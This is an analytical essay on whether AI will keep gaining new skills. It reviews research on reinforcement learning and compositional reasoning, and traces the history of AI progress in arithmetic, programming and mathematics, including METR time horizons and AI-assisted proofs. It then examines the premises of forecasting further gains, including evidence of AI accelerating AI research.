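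*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* provides further evidence from a small artificial language in which the researchers knew everything the model had seen in pretraining. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even when given far more attempts. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) also uses a language of this kind, and the higher-level strategies it describes include compressing several successive steps into one and combining independent steps.

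### When combining skills does not work

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) obtained a less favourable result in *Select and Improve*. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10, which wrapped around like the hours on a clock, and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols. Some problems gave a starting number and a series of steps and asked for the result. Others gave the steps and the result and asked for the starting number. A model could work forward through the steps, which suits the first kind of problem, or backward from the result, which suits the second.

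The researchers taught some copies of the model one strategy and other copies both, using problems of two to five steps. They then applied reinforcement learning with problems of six to nine steps.

| Strategies taught beforehand | Accuracy on longer problems before reinforcement learning | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

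The copy that could use both strategies had been choosing between them at random, but quickly learned which to use for each kind of problem. The backward-only copy improved from 39% to 96% on the problems that suited its strategy but stayed at about 12% on the rest, and no copy developed the strategy it lacked.

In another experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained problems together so that the answer to one fed into the next. If the model's earlier training had included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning extended its ability to chains of three to five. If the earlier training had included no chains, the model did not improve, although it could solve each problem separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results.

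The two results may differ because the models had different success rates before reinforcement learning. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that a model has to produce some complete correct solutions during training to improve. Qu found that models that reliably carried out each part could still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution, but a modest amount of earlier training on combined examples made large gains possible. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, so reinforcement learning had successes to reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began reinforcement learning with chains of three to five, which a model with no experience of chains may never have solved.

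Other experiments also show that learning the parts is often not enough. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to update lists, trees and other ways of storing data. A single operation might be to insert a 4 into the list 1, 2, 3, while a combined task might be to insert a 4, delete the first number and then insert a 5. Practice on single operations helped little with combined tasks, but practice on combined tasks helped with both. Errors accumulate over long sequences, which can also lead to situations that rarely arise in single operations. Combined practice helped only modestly when a task required a skill missing from the training, such as handling data in several dimensions.

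A small trial in which models had to call software tools showed the same pattern. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two skills separately almost always failed to generalise to problems that needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. Forecasters should therefore be careful about inferring that AI can do a job because it can do each of its tasks. An AI system that can read an invoice, apply a tax rule and fill in a form may still be unable to complete a tax return.

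### The cost of a first success

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes mathematically how the number of answers that reinforcement learning has to check depends on the base model. In the paper's simplified setting, if the base model gives the right answer with probability α and developers want to reduce the chance of error to ε, that number is roughly proportional to 1/α + 1/ε. If the base model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts rather than once in 100, the first term is 100 times as large.

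Training can become impractical when the base model does no better than random guessing. If an answer has 20 tokens with ten options for each, there are 10^20 possible answers. A model told only whether its whole answer is right might have to try them all, but 200 tries would be enough if it were told whether each token was right. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that checking each step of an answer can keep the amount of training needed from growing exponentially with the answer's length.

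This barrier is a worst-case result for a model in which only the final layer learns and each question has exactly one correct response. Real models can sometimes avoid it by starting with easier problems. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, practice on two-function problems raised the success rate on four-function problems, so the model did not have to find its first four-function solution by luck.

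### Rare successes as an early sign

If reinforcement learning mostly makes rare successes reliable, a base model's rare successes are an early sign of its next usable skill. A forecaster could give the model several hundred attempts at each task on a fixed list and record which tasks it completes at least once. A task it completes once in a hundred attempts is a better candidate for the next round of training than one it never completes. This method requires recognising success, which is much harder for a business strategy than for an arithmetic problem.

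A model's rare successes are better evidence of which tasks are within reach than of how soon a model will do them reliably. On competition problems that Yue and colleagues kept out of training, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 10.2% with one attempt and 69.1% with 256 attempts. After 450 training steps, the model solved 28.3% with one attempt, which closed only 31% of the gap between the base model's two scores. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, training raised the one-attempt score from 34.5% to 76.3%. The base model had scored 96.2% with 256 attempts, so training closed 68% of the gap.

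Forecasters can also miss skills if they only sample the base model many times. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the base model failed to solve many of the five-function problems even in 1,024 attempts, though the trained model could solve them. A forecaster should also check whether the model can do the parts of a task and whether it ever succeeds at simpler combinations of them. If it does, training on those combinations may enable it to do the harder task.

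It is uncertain how well these findings apply to the largest systems. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs took two to three hours on at most four chips. The invented tasks also divide neatly into parts, unlike most real work. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that new abilities do seem to emerge when training continues on difficult problems, and they think how this happens may be the most important question their work leaves open.

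Reinforcement learning can make a model useful for a task by making rare successes reliable, so the fixed-skills forecast would not follow even if this training never created a skill in the strict sense. The ceiling that Yue and colleagues found also applies to a particular base model. Developers can raise it by pretraining a better model, adding data that demonstrates the missing skill, or finding new training methods, such as rewarding individual steps. A forecaster who expects no wholly new skills must argue that all of these will fail, and evidence about reinforcement learning on a fixed base model can't show that.

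## How AI came to do arithmetic, write code and do research

Dickens's argument depends on the claim that AI was of little use for arithmetic, programming or mathematical research five years ago and is now good at all three. Developers and outside researchers tested models on this kind of work throughout those years, so their results can show roughly when models gained each ability.

### Arithmetic

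In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on several kinds of arithmetic. It used 2,000 random problems of each kind and counted only exactly correct answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes the test, and *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists the scores with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| Problem | No examples | Several examples |
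|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 77% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 34% | 80% |
| Four-digit addition | 4% | 26% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7% | 9% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 20% | 29% |

GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers perfectly when the prompt included solved examples, but it got nine out of ten five-digit sums wrong. It was not just repeating sums from its training text. OpenAI searched that text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test and found only 17 of them. Many of the wrong answers also came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake typical of working a sum out.

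The first gains came from scale. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters solved only about half of two-digit addition and subtraction problems, and less than a tenth of every other kind of arithmetic problem tested.

Models also struggled with arithmetic because they split long numbers into tokens in unpredictable ways. Their accuracy depended heavily on how often the numbers appeared in their training text. According to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on these models, GPT-3 could add large numbers that are common in text, such as 12345678 and 87654321, but was poor at adding large numbers in general.

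A change of notation helped GPT-2, a smaller and much weaker predecessor of GPT-3, do arithmetic. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) trained GPT-2 on numbers broken into their parts, so that 18954 became "4 units, 5 tens, 9 hundreds" and so on. It then did well on four- and five-digit addition and subtraction. Putting the same notation in GPT-3's prompt, without further training, made GPT-3 perform worse. The paper concluded that multiplication would require a higher level of reasoning.

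Models trained on short sums often could not do longer ones. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) describes a model, DeBERTa, trained on sums of up to five digits. It got nearly all sums of those lengths right and none of the longer ones, even when it wrote out its steps. The paper also describes tests in which GPT-3 could call small programs to do parts of the calculation.

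By 2025 much smaller models could do simple sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four open models that nobody had fine-tuned for arithmetic. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, got every addition and subtraction right, and the other two scored at least 98.5%. The smaller Llama model has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, so much of the improvement since 2020 must come from better training data and methods.

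Long multiplication remained difficult for models that had to answer without working through intermediate steps. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) reports that two Llama 2 models gave the correct first digit of 592 × 392 (232,064) with high confidence, but rounding to 600 × 400 is enough to find that digit. The researchers thought the models had probably not learned a general method for multiplying and would need to break such problems into steps.

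The AI agents of late 2026 can write out the steps of a calculation, or write and run a short program, which can handle long numbers almost as easily as short ones. For someone who wants a sum done, AI has gained the skill, even if the model is worse at arithmetic without a program.

### From single functions to whole programs

The change was clearer in programming. In 2021 OpenAI published HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short problems that each ask for one working function. GPT-3 solved none of them. OpenAI's Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model with extra training on public code, solved 28.8% on the first attempt and about 70% when given 100 attempts at each. Codex was much smaller than GPT-3, so its advantage came from the code it had trained on.

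SWE-bench, a harder test published in 2023, gives a model a reported fault in a real open-source project. The model must change the code so that the project's tests pass. At first the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, fixed about 2% of the faults. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a score of about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a version limited to clearly specified problems. Some of the rise comes from removing unclear problems, but most of it comes from better models. The newer score also leaves little room to measure further progress.

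METR's time horizon covers the whole period on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a fault in the input to a chemistry simulation takes nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a program to do it, takes 56 minutes. Making a financial program run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

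The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to several hours by the end of 2025. METR (2026) recalculated its estimates in January 2026 with 228 tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon from just over two hours to more than three and a half. The table uses the new estimates except for GPT-2, which METR did not retest.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
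| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

The horizon's doubling time depends on where the trend starts. METR put it at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days and 17-fold if it doubles every 89. The doubling time also depends on the tasks used. With the older set, it was 109 days since 2024 rather than 89. Adding models released up to April 2026 barely changed the longer trends. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg shows doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

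METR's estimates became less dependable as models caught up with its tasks. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The January set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, along with a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The warning means METR had run out of suitable tasks, and is no reason to think progress had stopped at 16 hours.

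The problems in HumanEval, released in 2021, needed only a few lines of code each. MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR and launched in June 2026, tests much longer projects. A model works alone for up to several weeks to rebuild a real program from scratch, and some of the programs have tens of thousands of lines. By July, the best model had scored 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

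Improving a working program seems easier for current models. Claude Opus 5.5 had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs and beat the experts' solutions on 86 of 100 tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026).

Longer tasks demand more than writing correct code. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by o1, a model OpenAI released a year later. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with only two for o1. o1 gave up too early in 16 cases, compared with eight for GPT-4, but the tasks it failed were harder. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of the progress to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, better reasoning and better use of tools.

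Reinforcement learning is a likely source of these habits, because a program's tests can supply the reward. Tools also matter, because a model can recover from a mistake only if it can run its program and see the error. Published comparisons don't show how much each contributed to the models developers sell, which differ from their predecessors in size, data and training at once.

### From competition problems to open ones

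Language models at first did poorly on MATH, a benchmark of school math competition problems that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. According to *Language Model Behavior*, the models solved less than 10% of the problems, even after training on similar ones.

Better pretraining and reinforcement learning both raised the scores. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the score of Yue and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a selection of MATH problems. But the base model had already solved about a third of them, far more than the models of 2021.

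The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for secondary-school students, sets six problems that require full proofs. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, but all of them failed on problem 6, usually the hardest. In July 2026 several systems got a perfect score of 42, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026).

Open research problems are a harder test. By mid-August 2026, Planned Obsolescence counted more than a dozen open questions that AI agents had settled with computer-checked proofs, most of them in the previous two months. Some readers objected that the agents still could not explain their work well enough to write a publishable paper. AI solved much more famous problems that autumn.

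The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month.

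On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Their proof, which relied heavily on AI, shows that blowup can happen with no outside force. Buckmaster says OpenAI's September proof used a method from his and Alpöge's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute affects how much of the September result can be credited to the agents.

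**The Riemann hypothesis.** On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers there are below any given number, and the hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far off the estimate can be. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that Riemann had connected the apparently irregular pattern of the primes to what is now called the zeta function. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of this function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. It implies that the formula's estimate of the number of primes below a trillion, of which there are about 37.6 billion, is off by at most about 1.1 million.

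Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves that exact statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, describes a further check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors. The published code also proves the hypothesis for a wider family of functions.

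Mathematicians know that the proof is right but do not yet understand it well. Rubinstein's draft explanation, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 intermediate statements that it did not prove. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge has said written versions of the full argument ran to more than 250,000 pages.

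The proof was also a collaboration. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting in a simpler area of mathematics and then moving to one that seemed to let him combine two ideas. He says one of Claude's suggestions near the end was crucial. The proof is therefore strong evidence that AI can contribute to research at the highest level, but weaker evidence that AI could have chosen and completed the project alone.

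**OpenAI's 377 results.** The 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 are a better example of work done with little human guidance. Most came from a single prompt, according to Torres's summary of a Quanta Magazine report, which contrasted them with Alpöge's months of guided work. None is as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, but the number of results is stronger evidence of a skill than the fame of any one of them.

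Several things besides better models made these results possible. Automatic proof checking lets a system make a huge number of attempts and discard the failures. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project used many agents at once, and Alpöge contributed expert judgment about where to look. But these methods help only if the model sometimes produces a good idea.

### Choosing which experiments to run

In most sciences a researcher has to decide which experiment to run next, and a computer cannot check that decision the way it can check a proof. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models make such decisions in AI research. Its eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist harmful prompts. To separate judgement about experiments from programming skill, the model being tested only proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every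 test, writes and runs the code.

Each attempt had 40 hours on one specialised chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks with the same coding model, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They compared how much computing time people and models needed to reach the same result. If the best expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model scored 2.

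GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03, and o1 scored 0.07. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it used experiments more efficiently than the best expert. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. The best models' scores doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

The quality of the final results, by contrast, improved at a steady rate. Each model's improvement on a weak starting solution, relative to the expert's, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Models became much quicker at matching an expert's result, but their lead over that result grew more slowly. Extrapolating these two trends leads to very different conclusions about 2027.

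To check whether the models had original ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had another AI model search the literature and classify 540 of the submitted solutions. Every component of those solutions already existed in some form. The better solutions mostly combined known methods, and some of the newer models' solutions changed one of the methods substantially. The human experts' solutions were similar, with 72% combining known methods, 8% changing one, and none introducing a new one. The test therefore gives no sign that the experts were more inventive than the models, though 40 hours may be too short for anyone to invent much.

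People were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the scores of the two models they tested fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop could have been due to chance.

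More thinking between experiments seemed to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results, its score rose by 38%. It wrote down predictions before seeing the results and searched the literature more widely. The gain could again have been due to chance, but Opus 5.0 also scored higher when ordinary settings let it reason for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest the overall trend may be a by-product of general improvement, since developers may not yet be training models specifically to choose experiments.

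TasteVal starts from a problem somebody else has chosen, and choosing worthwhile problems may be a separate skill. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark bears on that skill, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with the recorded preference about 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The benchmark measures agreement with experts rather than whether the research succeeded, so a model with good but unusual judgement would also score badly.

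### How Dickens's dates compare with the record

Dickens's dates for programming fit the record best. Dickens writes in Philosophical Multicore that AI could not write working code until 2021, and then only in short pieces that people had to check. HumanEval results support this, since GPT-3 solved none of the problems and Codex solved more than a quarter.

Dickens dates autonomous programming to 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimate that a software task has to take a person about an hour before it could be worth paying for as a separate project. METR's time horizon reached one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. For a user who needs success 80% of the time, the horizon is four to six times shorter and would have reached one hour at about the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Programmers who were willing to correct mistakes had found AI useful well before either date.

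The claim that AI could not reliably do arithmetic in 2021 is true of long sums and multiplication, but GPT-3 had added two-digit numbers perfectly in 2020 when the prompt included examples. Arithmetic is Dickens's weakest example of a new skill, because some of the later progress was on longer versions of a task that AI could already do.

Dickens understates how good AI was at mathematics in 2025. The essay describes AI in August 2025 as good enough to help with mathematics homework but unable to do original research. A month earlier, AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is far beyond homework. The step from there to the open problems of 2026 was still large, but smaller than Dickens implies.

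Dickens also wrote in August 2026 that AI was settling century-old conjectures every week. More than a dozen open questions in about two months is more than one a week, but Planned Obsolescence does not give the questions' ages.

Dickens concedes in a footnote to the essay that almost all AI proofs up to that point had been counterexamples. A counterexample is a single case that disproves a general claim. For example, 9 disproves the claim that every odd number greater than 1 is prime, because it is 3 × 3. Finding a counterexample can be extremely hard, but it suits a system that can try many candidates and check each one. Proving a general claim requires an argument that covers every case, and there are often infinitely many.

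The Navier–Stokes results only partly answer this concern. Proving that a flow blows up takes a long argument, but the flow is still a counterexample to the claim that smooth flows always stay smooth. The Riemann hypothesis is a fuller answer. A single zero of the zeta function in the wrong place would have disproved it, and computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding one. But the function has infinitely many zeros, so no number of such checks could have proved the hypothesis.

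## The argument from past gains to future ones, premise by premise

AI's record in arithmetic, programming and mathematics shows that it has gained skills before. A forecast of further gains needs more assumptions, and Philosophical Multicore leaves most of them unstated. In full, the argument is:

1. AI recently gained several skills it had lacked.
2. Whatever produced those gains is still at work.
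3. Nothing known marks the present boundary of AI's skills as the last.
4. So AI will probably gain more new skills.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is only probable. Dickens comes closest to stating what the argument assumes about the future. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything people can, before long "unless we hit a natural wall or intentionally stop building AI". A natural wall would be a last boundary, and a decision to stop would remove the causes of the gains.

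### Skills that people expected and AI did not gain

A list of AI's gains written in 2026 can easily leave out the skills that people expected and AI failed to acquire, because they have no date of arrival. Holden Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021) describes the order in which some people casually imagined AI would take over work. Truck drivers and assembly-line workers would go first, then teachers and IT support staff, then doctors and lawyers, and finally scientists. Karnofsky thought it would be "polite" of AI to advance like this, but he did not count on it. AI agents have since settled open research questions in mathematics, while most trucks still have human drivers. Dickens's account of what AI has learned does not mention truck driving.

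The omission doesn't undo any of the gains, so the first premise still holds, but it does affect how often a forecaster should expect new skills. Suppose someone in 2021 had listed skills AI lacked, and AI had gained five of them by 2026. If each missing skill had the same chance *h* of arriving in any year, the share still missing after five years is (1 − *h*)^5. The table gives *h* for lists of three different lengths, then applies it to ten further skills, assuming that they arrive independently.

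| Skills on the 2021 list | Gained by 2026 | Yearly chance for each skill | Chance of gaining at least one of ten more in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 18% | 86% |
| 20 | 5 | 6% | 44% |
| 50 | 5 | 2% | 19% |

Five successes would support a confident forecast of new skills if they came from a list of eight, but only a doubtful one if the list had fifty entries. Dickens reports successes without saying how long the list was. To estimate a success rate, a forecaster therefore needs a list written in advance, such as the BIG-Bench tasks that every model was failing in 2022.

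Lists written in advance have the opposite fault of leaving out skills that nobody thought to include. Erdil points to a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. It omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, so a forecaster who scored AI against it would have missed most of what happened next.

### Growth that levels off

One objection to the second premise is that growth often starts out exponential and then flattens. The usual model is the logistic curve, which rises towards a ceiling. If a quantity starts at 1, roughly doubles each year at first and has a ceiling of 1,000, its value after *t* years is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−*t*)).

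| Year | Doubling without limit | Levelling off at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |

In year five the two curves differ by 3%, which is too little for any measure of AI to detect. METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, ran from 2.8 to 12 hours. By the time the difference is obvious, growth has already slowed a lot. Several years of steady doubling are therefore weak evidence against a ceiling a few years ahead.

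A curve can also flatten because the test limits how high scores can go. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the best score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, then to 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. Between 2023 and 2025, AI learned to complete hour-long programming tasks by itself, even though extrapolating the last three MMLU scores would have suggested that progress was ending.

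Forecasters can't tell from the shape of a curve whether a ceiling is near, so they have to look at what is causing the gains. The recent gains came mainly from larger and better pretraining, reinforcement learning, and tools that let models check their work. More recently, AI's help with research has also contributed.

### Research acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on these causes comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 and took no payment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed roughly fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), staff numbers and the company's use of AI.

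METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026), quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

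METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Ben Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

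These figures are uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

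Critics have proposed other readings of the same scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when the company introduced its Mythos models, with no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) agrees that a jump alone does not fit the scores, but finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well.

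In an Alignment Forum comment, Matheus Popst suggests that the acceleration may be temporary because developers have been scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point. A method that uses 1% of a company's computing budget can grow a hundredfold before it uses the whole budget, but after that it can grow only as fast as the budget does. Popst adds that the index began to accelerate at least 18 months before AI was helping researchers with their code. METR's finding about training compute counts against the scaling explanation for the past year at Anthropic, but a method could still have taken a growing share of the budget even if the total was growing no faster than before.

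These disputes matter a great deal for forecasting when AI will surpass people, but less for the second premise, which requires only that progress continue. Even at METR's lowest figure, 1.1, Anthropic's models were improving slightly faster than in the period when AI learned to program autonomously. If the jump was a one-off and the pace falls back to its earlier level, AI will still be improving as fast as it did when it gained the skills on Dickens's list.

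### Whether the pace can last

Each improvement to AI tends to be harder to find than the last. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates how much help researchers must be getting to overcome this. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

The calculation assumes a model's capability depends on "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms ("compute multipliers"). When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add, so total growth is *c* + *m*, where *c* comes from compute and *m* from algorithms. If total growth doubles while *c* stays the same, algorithmic growth has to rise from *m* to 2*m* + *c*. That is three times its old rate if compute and algorithms had contributed equally, and closer to twice if algorithms had contributed most of the growth. Cotra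 uses a range of two to three times.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computing power, researchers would have to work four times as fast to double their output and nine times as fast to triple it. Several months of faster progress have used up the easiest improvements, so Cotra estimates that the necessary speed-up is now perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

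This arithmetic is a reason to be cautious about the second premise. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new rate of progress. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself with computing power and human labour fixed, and found that it did in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli estimates that AI is probably taking over new research tasks fast enough to sustain the acceleration, but that its efficiency at tasks it has already taken over is improving at a borderline rate.

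The argument does not need self-sustaining acceleration, however. AI gained its earlier skills without it, and developers are still adding computing power. If Tadepalli's model turned out to support the pessimists' view, new skills would probably arrive more slowly.

The supply of computing power could also limit future gains. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has access to data that outsiders lack. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. A chip shortage would therefore not immediately end the gains, though Kaplan calls compute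 "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Compute and algorithms are also hard to separate, because some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a design that uses only part of the network at a time might be 1.1 times as efficient as the alternative in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in one of 10^25. If training runs stopped growing, developers would miss some of these gains. Davidson expects the effect to be small, given how companies probably measure their progress.

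Developers could also choose to slow down, a decision that forecasters could not predict from any performance trend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so in September 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. These limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, reports Kaplan's concern that such a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning. If it did, restricting pretraining, one cause of new skills, would strengthen another.

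The causes of the gains are therefore very likely to keep working for the next year or so, though the evidence gets weaker after that and it is less clear what they will produce. METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) predicts much broader gains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel argues from progress on verifiable tasks that AI will soon match the best human AI researchers, and that automated research will then produce AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. The last step requires automated researchers to find ways to teach skills that today's methods teach badly. Faster research makes that more likely, but METR's figures don't measure it.

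### Goodman's riddle and the present boundary

The third premise is only that no known evidence shows that the present boundary is the last. A critic can reply that no evidence shows the boundary will move, either. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general form of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second statement implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue.

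The history of AI fits two rules in the same way:

- *Gains continue:* AI gains new skills in most years.
- *Gains stop now:* AI gains new skills in most years up to the end of 2026 and none afterwards.

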